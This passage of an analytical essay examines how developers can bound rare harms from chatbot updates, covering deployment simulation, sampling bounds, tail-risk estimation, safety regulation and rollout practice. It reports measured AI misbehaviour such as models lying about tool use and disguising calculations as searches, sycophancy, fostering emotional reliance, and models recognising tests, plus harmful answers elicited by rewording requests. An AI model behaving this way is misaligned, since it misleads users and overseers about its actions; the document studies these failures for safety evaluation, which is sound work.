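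Population statistics would not easily reveal the effect either. Suppose that one in 10,000 of those 800 million people, or 80,000, would die by suicide in a year without any chatbot. If ChatGPT raised or lowered that number by 1%, it would cause or prevent 800 deaths, and ordinary variation from year to year could hide the change. ChatGPT could also cause some deaths and prevent others, in which case the total might not change at all.

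A service with 800 million users could keep a promise to hold every user's yearly risk below one in a million and still expect up to 800 victims a year. Even a court's finding that ChatGPT caused one of the deaths would therefore not show that such a promise had been broken.

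## What tests before release can detect

Lawsuits and usage records reveal a harm only after people have suffered it. Testing an update before release can prevent only the harms that the tests can detect, and OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. In June 2026 the company published a method called deployment simulation, which has a new model continue real conversations to forecast how often it will misbehave. The forecasts are averages over replies, so evidence about the users who fare worst requires far more data or a different kind of test.

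### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method. Two of them, Williams and Carroll, had also worked on the experiment with simulated users' approval. The simulation has five steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
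2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. For each known kind, a language model grades every reply according to fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

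Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Real conversations are useful because models seldom mistake them for tests, in which the models might behave differently. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test cases.

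OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content, such as hate or violence, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large. Its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

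The simplest forecast, that every rate will stay where it was under the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of these but only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't choose the better method for each kind.

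The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The researchers revised these forecasts after the model's release but finalized them before looking at the outcomes.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
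| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the production system closely enough. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since made simulated tools more realistic for coding agents, partly by giving the simulator the original tool results and a copy of the code. A model shown one real and one simulated session then misidentified the real one 49.5% of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed.

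The error on emotional reliance matters more for vulnerable users. The forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the observed rate was two and a half times the previous model's. The 92% figure does not cover emotional reliance or delusions, because the set of difficult prompts has no scores for them.

### Who is missing from an average over replies

Deployment simulation is more likely than standard tests to expose a chatbot like the one that misled 2% of its simulated users. Suppose one conversation in 100 asks for the kind of advice on which that chatbot misled users, and 2% of those conversations come from gameable users. A simulation of 200,000 replies would then include about 40 replies to gameable users asking for this advice. An auditor could find the pattern if the replay included the chatbot's memory of each user and the grader recognised the harm. But the overall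 rate of bad replies doesn't show how they are distributed among users, and it would rise by only 20 per 100,000, which is less than the forecast error for calculator hacking.

The sample also excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People in a crisis may be especially likely to want a private conversation, so the sample could underrepresent the people of most concern.

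The researchers calculated a detection threshold for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. They assumed that there were at most ten such kinds, and that their audit would find any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A kind that occurs at a rate of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing any of the ten is then at most 5%. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds, which supports the claim that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000.

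OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies a day would send 5,000 bad ones. For rare and severe risks, the company therefore still uses stress tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

### How much data a rare harm requires

Suppose a developer tests n conversations and finds no serious harm. If the true risk per conversation is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

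(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent conversations finds no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the risk of failure per conversation is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. To show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs 300,000 conversations without a failure. A risk just under that limit would still give someone who has 1,000 conversations a year about a 1% chance of a failure each year.

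If the claim is about a group that makes up 0.1% of users, all 300,000 conversations have to come from that group. If the group uses the service as much as everyone else, a random sample would need 300 million conversations to include that many. That is over 200 times as many as Williams and colleagues analysed across four releases.

A safe model could easily fail this test. If its true risk is 1 in 200,000, half the limit, the chance of no failures in 300,000 conversations is only 22%. Even at 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. A developer who allows one failure needs about 470,000 conversations to support the same claim, and needs even more for a safe model to pass reliably.

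The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every harmful reply and that the conversations are independent. If the grader misses half of the harmful replies, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 300,000 conversations came from only 300 people, and harm depended mainly on who the person was, the sample would be closer to 300 observations than 300,000. The model could then regularly fail up to 1% of the group.

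### Sampling the people most at risk

A developer can avoid collecting 300 million conversations by oversampling the vulnerable group. It can still recover the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by that group's share of users. Some of the conversations a classifier flags will come from people outside the group. If only 39% come from the group, as with the hypothetical classifier for psychosis and mania, the developer needs about 770,000 flagged conversations to get 300,000 relevant ones. That is still far fewer than 300 million, but oversampling doesn't help detect harm to people the classifier misses, or to a group nobody has thought of, such as users whose favourite colour is red.

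Even a perfect sample of users bounds only the group's average risk, because nobody can collect enough data on any one person. A single user's record would have to cover 300 years without harm to support a 1% limit on that user's yearly risk.

Testing a claim about users also requires following users over time rather than checking individual replies. In deployment simulation, the candidate model writes only one reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. This can reveal a reply that encourages emotional reliance, but not the reliance that develops over months of such replies. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were estimating rates per reply, for which any one user's history matters much less.

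To test a yearly guarantee, a developer could draw users at random and replay a year of each person's conversations, with another model playing the user. The share of simulated users who came to harm would estimate the yearly risk per user. By the same arithmetic, showing that this risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 simulated years without harm. The result would also depend on how realistically the simulated users responded, including how they rated the replies that a learning system would be trained on.

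### Asking the same question again

Most tests ask each question once, which can hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

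All five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than inability. Across the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once exceeded the rate of succeeding consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. These questions were chosen because a failure would be surprising, so the scores do not measure error rates in everyday use.

Repeated testing can show whether a model fails at random on 3% of tries or always fails on the same 3% of questions, and therefore fails the same people. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on one exam, so a blind person who relies on a model to describe pictures could have a far worse experience than the average user.

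Repeating each request also exposes rarer failures, which a test that records one answer per request would usually miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. One Llama model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it gave 10,000 answers to each.

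Wording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The chance was 1.5 in 1,000 for the most dangerous rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone. A per-interaction guarantee has to cover both versions. Harmful answers to these requests would mostly hurt people other than the user, but the same sensitivity to wording could expose two users with the same problem to very different risks.

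### Searching for failures and estimating their probability

An adversarial search can disprove a guarantee much faster than random sampling. If testers find one realistic message to which the model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, they have refuted a per-interaction limit of one in a million. They can conclude little about an aggregate guarantee from that result, because nobody knows how often users send the message. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a model is safe, since the testers may have missed the messages that produce harmful replies.

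Importance sampling can turn a search into an estimate of probability. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, q, that produces harmful answers more often than the original, p. They draw k answers x₁, …, x_k from the unsafe version and calculate

(1/k) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The ratio corrects for the altered model's bias. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model, the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate risks of about that size with 500 answers, but 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which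 a developer has. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

The number of possible inputs is a separate difficulty. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a random input would make a tiny model produce a particular token, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, and the researchers checked the estimates against 4.3 billion runs. They compared two approaches:

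- Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects for having searched.
- Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends it to cases nobody has observed. The better version splits each observation into two parts and recombines them, so 65,000 observations yield over four billion artificial ones.

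Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling. But the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, which are very unlike conversations, and the output was a single token.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that a search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so returns an estimate of zero. Recombining internal activity avoids this but tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts being recombined are not really independent. For a safety limit, an overestimate is usually the better error, since an estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

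A third technique estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, and search for similar prompts that produce more extreme behaviour. If each of five stages keeps a tenth of the cases, the final behaviour has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The researchers used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 write excessively long answers. The method does not need access to the model's weights, but its prompts are artificial, and the researchers warn against treating its results as rates in deployment.

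### Extrapolating from the highest observed risks

A per-user guarantee depends on the highest risk, which is likely to be higher among a million users than in any small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to predict the increase. For each test question, they measure the probability p that the model behaves badly, even if it never does so in the test. They convert the ten highest probabilities to scores of

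−ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers fit this line and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 (ignoring the minus sign). The line predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance of a bad answer, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of the first 1,000.

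In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000. Their prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this task, predictions were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because covering every possible harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

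This is the most promising statistical method for a per-user claim because it forecasts a maximum instead of an average. A developer could in principle replace questions with simulated users and predict the highest risk among millions of people. But Jones and colleagues did not test users, and they drew their test and deployment questions from the same source. Their forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase, while going from 900 users to ChatGPT's 800 million would be nearly a millionfold increase.

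The method also depends on risk rising smoothly towards the most vulnerable people. Under policy B, a random sample of 900 users has a 41% chance of including none of the 1,000 exposed people. Every risk measured in that sample would then be zero, and a line fitted to those measurements could not predict the exposed people's 5% risk.

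## How each guarantee changes the decision to release an update

A developer must decide whether to release an update even when no test can show the highest risk any user will face. Regulators of rocket launches and chemical plants make similar decisions, and they limit both the risk to each person and the harm to many people. AI rules rarely contain a numerical limit of either kind.

### Limits for launches and chemical plants

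US rules for commercial space launches (eCFR, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*) limit both the expected number of casualties (people killed or seriously injured) from a launch and the probability that any one person will be a casualty. In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives guideline limits on the risk of death from work and industry.

| People at risk | Limit for one person | Limit for many people |
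|---|---|---|
| US launches: the public | 1 in 1,000,000 per launch | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch |
| US launches: staff at neighbouring sites | 1 in 100,000 per launch | 0.0002 expected casualties per launch |
| UK industry: the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more |
| UK industry: workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | The same |

For the public, the number of people at risk determines which launch limit is stricter. If 100 people each face the maximum individual risk, together they reach the collective limit. With fewer people, the individual limit is stricter, while with 100,000 people, the collective limit keeps their average risk to 1 in a billion. Both limits apply to a single launch, so someone who lives under the path of 100 launches a year could face a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000. Similarly, if a developer limited only the risk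 from each update, a person's total risk could still build up over many updates.

A separate launch rule covers failures that could hurt many people at once. The operator can meet it by using a system that aborts the flight, by showing that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened, or by demonstrating that the vehicle is reliable enough.

HSE's approach closely resembles a floor plus an average. It regards a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons, and a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which involves comparing costs and benefits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion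 that companies close to the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. At that value, preventing a tenth of an expected death is worth £165,000, so such a company might have to spend up to £1.65 million on a measure that does so.

HSE also gives an example of a risk that was low on average but higher for some people. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords avoided simple safety checks and put their tenants at greater risk, so HSE used firm enforcement and targeted publicity.

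If the harm in policies A and B were death, policy A would put every user exactly at HSE's limit for the public, and policy B would put 1,000 people at 500 times that limit. But about 100 people a year would die under policy A. HSE's limit on large accidents would not prevent this, because the deaths would be separate events. HSE recognizes that a low risk to each person can add up to an unacceptable total, but it gives no numerical limit for that total.

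### Why a launch company can calculate one person's risk

Suppose a rocket can fail in several ways, numbered k. The risk to person i is then

rᵢ = Σₖ P(failure k) · P(person i is hurt | failure k)

*Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* describes individual risk as the highest risk to any one person affected, and collective risk as the sum of the risks to everyone affected. A company that has the numbers for one limit therefore has the numbers for the other. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) says the same about industrial plants.

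The calculation relies on analyses listed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), which cover the rocket's path in normal and malfunctioning flight, its debris, the population underneath, and the probability of failure. Debris follows the laws of physics, and a person's risk depends mostly on where they are, so the operator can clear an area where the risk is too high. The operator must use methods whose results are at least as cautious as the evidence from past accidents and tests.

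For a chatbot, both probabilities in the formula are hard to estimate. The chance of a harmful reply depends on what the user writes, and an update can change it for everyone. The chance that such a reply hurts the user depends on their health, their state of mind and whether they have anyone else to ask, which the developer mostly cannot see. The developer also has no reliable record of past accidents, because it seldom knows whether the chatbot caused a given harm.

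### What AI laws and safety frameworks protect

The EU AI Act explicitly covers learning from deployment, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. This class does not normally include ordinary chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This addresses feedback loops like the one that drove away a minority in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, but it sets no limit on harm to a group or a person. Developers must also declare the system's accuracy, but they could report it as an average.

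The Act also requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Under *Recital 128*, a change that may affect a system's compliance normally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning, if the developer specified the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how this exception fits with the EU's rules on medical devices.

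In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 therefore binds nobody in December 2026, and the assessment in Article 43 has little to check until Article 15 applies. Most systems already in service on those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. People could argue over whether that includes a system whose weights keep changing while its design stays the same. The Act's recital on monitoring after release does address harm to a single person, since it calls for developers to report serious incidents, including any that lead to a death.

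The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get updates approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The plan has to state what results an update must achieve, so it is in effect a release test approved by the regulator. According to The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*, the plan must also say how often updates will occur, whether they are automatic, and whether every device gets the same one. IMDRF (2026), an international forum of medical device regulators, describes plans with the same three parts.

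These plans mainly protect groups. The FDA wants an updated device to remain safe and effective "across the intended use populations", and tells manufacturers to consider race, disease severity, sex and age. But a good result for women over 65, for example, is an average, so the update could still harm some of them. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of the device or an injunction.

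Few manufacturers use the plans. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The plans also have no record with chatbots, since the FDA does not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). The FDA has asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

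California has two relevant laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to developers of the models that take the most computation to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, and all developers covered by the law must publish a report when they release a substantially modified model. The law sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. A hundred separate suicides would not meet its definition, and a long series of small updates might never include one substantial enough to require a report.

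SB 243 protects individual users of companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law gives each user a right to these precautions and a remedy if the operator omits them, but it doesn't limit the risk that remains, so an operator could follow every required procedure and still release an update that makes a few users much worse off.

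Developers' own safety frameworks are closer to SB 53. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also focus on large-scale dangers. These frameworks mostly require stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous capabilities, so they would not have stopped the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception, and it has decided to test new models for emotional reliance. These commitments are more relevant to individual users, but neither sets a maximum risk for a user.

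### One update under four release rules

In an invented example, a chatbot with a million users gets an update that recognises medical emergencies better and gives more detailed diet plans. The table shows each user's yearly risk of serious harm, which a real developer could only estimate.

| Users | Number | Risk with the old version | Risk with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults recovering from an eating disorder | 1,000 | 0.01% | 2% |
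| Other adults | 899,000 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Teenagers | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.012% |

The developer is considering four rules:

- No worse on average. The expected number of victims falls from 100 a year to 68, so the developer releases the update immediately.
- No worse for any listed group. The developer has listed adults and teenagers. The average risk for adults falls, but the risk for teenagers rises slightly, so the developer spends four weeks bringing it back to 0.01%.
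- A CVaR limit of 0.1% on the average risk of the worst-off 1% of users. The update's figure is 0.21%, so the developer spends 12 weeks reducing the risk for people with eating disorders to 0.8%, which brings the figure down to 0.09%.
- A cap of 0.1% on every user's risk. The developer releases the update immediately but refers every conversation about weight loss to a human adviser.

Suppose that 50,000 users, including all 1,000 with eating disorders, ask about weight loss ten times a year each, and that the advisers keep the risk for those 1,000 people at 0.01%. Each referral takes five minutes. The update also saves users a million hours a year in total. These are the results for the first year:

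| Rule | Expected victims | Highest individual risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 68 | 2% | None beyond the harm |
| Listed groups | 69 | 1.8% | A 4-week delay; users lose 77,000 hours |
| CVaR limit | 66 | 0.6% | A 12-week delay; users lose 231,000 hours |
| Per-user cap | 48 | 0.012% | 500,000 referrals; 42,000 staff hours |

People with eating disorders make up 0.1% of users but suffer 29% of the harm under the average rule. The rule for listed groups delays the update because of two extra victims a year among teenagers, but misses about 20 among people with eating disorders because the improvement for other adults offsets them. The delay also keeps everyone on the old version for longer, so total harm is no lower than under the average rule.

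The developer could not verify the result for teenagers by counting victims, because distinguishing a risk of 0.012% from one of 0.01% with the usual statistical standards would take about 4.3 million teenagers on each version for a year, and the service has only 100,000. The developer would instead have to compare something more common, such as the rate of bad replies, and allow a small margin. Listing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If an update changes nothing and the developer tests 20 separate groups, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem worse off.

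The CVaR limit responds to the danger for people with eating disorders, but it still permits a risk of 0.8% because it averages their risk with that of 9,000 safer users. The per-user cap limits harm best in this example, partly because everyone at high risk asks about the same subject. The developer could save staff time by replacing the advisers with refusals, but then 49,000 people who could have used the advice safely would get none. The developer might do better to keep the old version, which was safe for high-risk users, for conversations about weight loss.

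Keeping to the cap leads to much more harm if the people at risk are hard to recognise. Suppose they ask about many subjects, and a classifier finds only 95% of them. The other 50 still have a 2% risk, which exceeds the cap for each of them, even though together they add only about one expected victim a year. If the developer cannot protect them another way, it has to keep the old version, and about 32 more people come to harm each year than under the unrestricted update. An ex ante contractualist could defend this choice unless the total extra harm became too great, as in Frick's larger mine case.

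### Testing 1,752 versions a year

A test that usually works can still fail over a year of frequent updates. At Cursor's five-hour pace, if 1% of a year's 1,752 versions are harmful and the test misses 5% of those, the expected number of harmful releases is

1,752 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.88

The chance that the test misses at least one harmful version is about 58%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the test would have to catch about 99.94% of harmful versions instead of 95%.

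A stricter test also blocks more harmless updates. If the original test wrongly blocks 5% of them, it stops about 87 a year, and if each blocked update causes a delay of one five-hour cycle, the total delay is 18 days. Suppose a stricter version misses only 1% of harmful updates but blocks 20% of harmless ones. It lowers the expected number of harmful releases to 0.18 but increases the total delay to 72 days. The extra 54 days may be reasonable for a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, but a code editor would benefit less from the stricter test.

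Releasing less often does not necessarily solve the problem. A weekly update would combine about 34 of the five-hourly changes. If each change independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the combined update has about a 29% chance of containing at least one harmful change. If testing still misses 5% of harmful updates, about 0.75 a year would get through. The main advantage of a weekly schedule is more time to test each version, follow users and ask experts to look at the results.

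Repeated testing can also let a harmful update through. If the developer slightly retrains a blocked update before each new attempt without removing the problem, and the test's errors are independent across attempts, the update has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reusing the same test questions makes this worse, because the developer may gradually select versions that do well on those questions but not in real conversations. Each new attempt therefore needs some fresh questions and a reason to think the original problem is gone.

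Statistical confidence has to cover the whole year too. If the developer calculates a 95% upper bound on the risk from each version, up to about 88 of the 1,752 bounds could be wrong on average. To be 95% confident that all of them are right, the developer can allow each bound only about a 1 in 35,000 chance of error. If no failures are observed, this takes about 3.5 times as many test conversations. For a limit of 1 in 100,000 per conversation, each version would need just over a million test conversations instead of 300,000, or about 1.8 billion a year across all versions.

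### Error budgets across updates

Engineers who run large internet services often use an error budget, the amount of failure they will accept over a given period. Once the service has used it up, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability. An AI developer could set a similar budget for serious harm, but aggregate and per-user guarantees require different budgets.

For an aggregate budget, the developer adds up the expected number of victims under every version. For a per-user budget, it adds up each person's risk separately. Let dᵥ be the fraction of the year that version v is in service, and rᵢᵥ the risk that user i would face in a full year with that version. For small risks spread evenly over time, the limit is roughly

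Σᵥ dᵥ · rᵢᵥ ≤ β

In the diet example, the update raises the yearly risk for people with eating disorders from 0.01% to 2%. With a yearly cap of 0.1%, they could use the update for about 16 days before exhausting their budget. Under an aggregate budget, the same 16 days would count as an improvement, because the update harms fewer people overall. One user's unused budget cannot offset another's excess, since that would turn the per-user guarantee back into an average.

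The per-user budget allows a developer to recover from some bad releases, provided it notices them quickly. This works only for risks that build up over time. If the first conversation after an update causes the harm, withdrawing the update a week later is too late. The developer must also use cautious estimates of risk, because otherwise a version whose danger nobody has measured would appear to use none of the budget.

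### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the developer gives an update to a small share of users, looks for problems, and then extends it to everyone. This works well for common problems. If a product has a million users and an update makes 1% of replies unusable, a trial with 10,000 users will reveal the problem within hours, and the other 990,000 will never encounter it.

Rare harms are harder to catch in this way. Suppose an update would seriously harm ten people a day in a population of a million, one victim in three complains, and the developer acts after the third complaint. On average, nine people are seriously harmed by then, whether the update went to everyone or to 1% of users. The third complaint arrives after about a day in a full release and after about three months in a 1% trial. Staging does reduce the harm while the developer responds. If complaints take two days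 to reach the right team and withdrawing the update takes another day, a full release harms 30 more people, compared with an average of 0.3 in the trial.

A five-hour trial with 1% of users would include only 0.02 victims on average, so it would almost certainly include none. The developer needs to track earlier and more common warning signs, such as replies that support a harmful plan, even if few of those replies lead to serious injury.

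The choice of early users also affects how harm is distributed. Suppose 0.88 harmful updates a year pass the release test, and staging catches 90% of them before they reach everyone. If the same 1% of users always go first, they receive all 0.88, ten times as many as everyone else. If the developer chooses a new 1% at random each time, every user can expect about 0.095 a year. The average is the same either way, so an aggregate guarantee does not favor either method, but rotating the early users greatly reduces the highest individual exposure. The early users could also be volunteers who understand the risk. Leaving vulnerable people out of the early stages protects them from untested versions, but the trial then provides no evidence about how updates affect them.

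Rollback means returning users to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If a system learns from deployment, restoring the old weights may not be enough, because the ratings that users gave the bad version may still be in the training data. Unless the developer removes those ratings or changes the reward, the next version could learn the same behaviour. A chatbot with a memory may also keep notes that the bad version wrote about a user. If harm developed gradually over 50 versions, returning to the version from five hours earlier would undo almost none of it.

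A rollback can also increase total harm. Similarly, US launch rules require an operator to set the limits for aborting a flight so that an abort does not create more collective risk than letting the rocket continue, according to eCFR. In the diet example, withdrawing the update from everyone would protect 1,000 people but raise the expected number of victims from 68 a year to 100. Rolling back the update only for conversations about weight loss would protect the same people and keep the better advice on emergencies. Before the release, the developer has to make sure that the old version will stay available and that these conversations can be directed to it.

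### Monitoring individual users

To notice that a user is becoming more dependent on a chatbot or more convinced of a delusion, the developer has to compare that person's recent conversations with those from weeks or months earlier. It can then respond before the person's risk budget runs out, for example by returning them to an older version or offering contact with a trained person.

This monitoring intrudes heavily on privacy because the most informative conversations are often the most intimate. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each week. In a population of a million, that is about 1,000 false alarms a week. If 100 people a year come to serious harm and the monitor identifies all of them, there would be about two real cases a week. Staff who investigated every alarm would read the private conversations of around 500 unaffected people for each person they might help. A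 list of users in distress would also be dangerous if it leaked or if an employer, insurer or abusive partner obtained it.

Developers can reduce this loss of privacy in several ways. A phone could calculate the warning score itself and contact the company only with the user's permission. The company could store a running score instead of full transcripts, delete old data after a few weeks, and let staff read a conversation only after a second automated check. Differential privacy is useful for publishing how common warning signs are, but it cannot identify the person who needs help.

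Users also need to be able to refuse monitoring, and some will have good reasons to. Others may be impossible to monitor because they use temporary chats or several accounts. The developer can still promise all these users that each reply will pass certain checks, but it can't honestly promise to limit their total risk over a year if that requires monitoring them.
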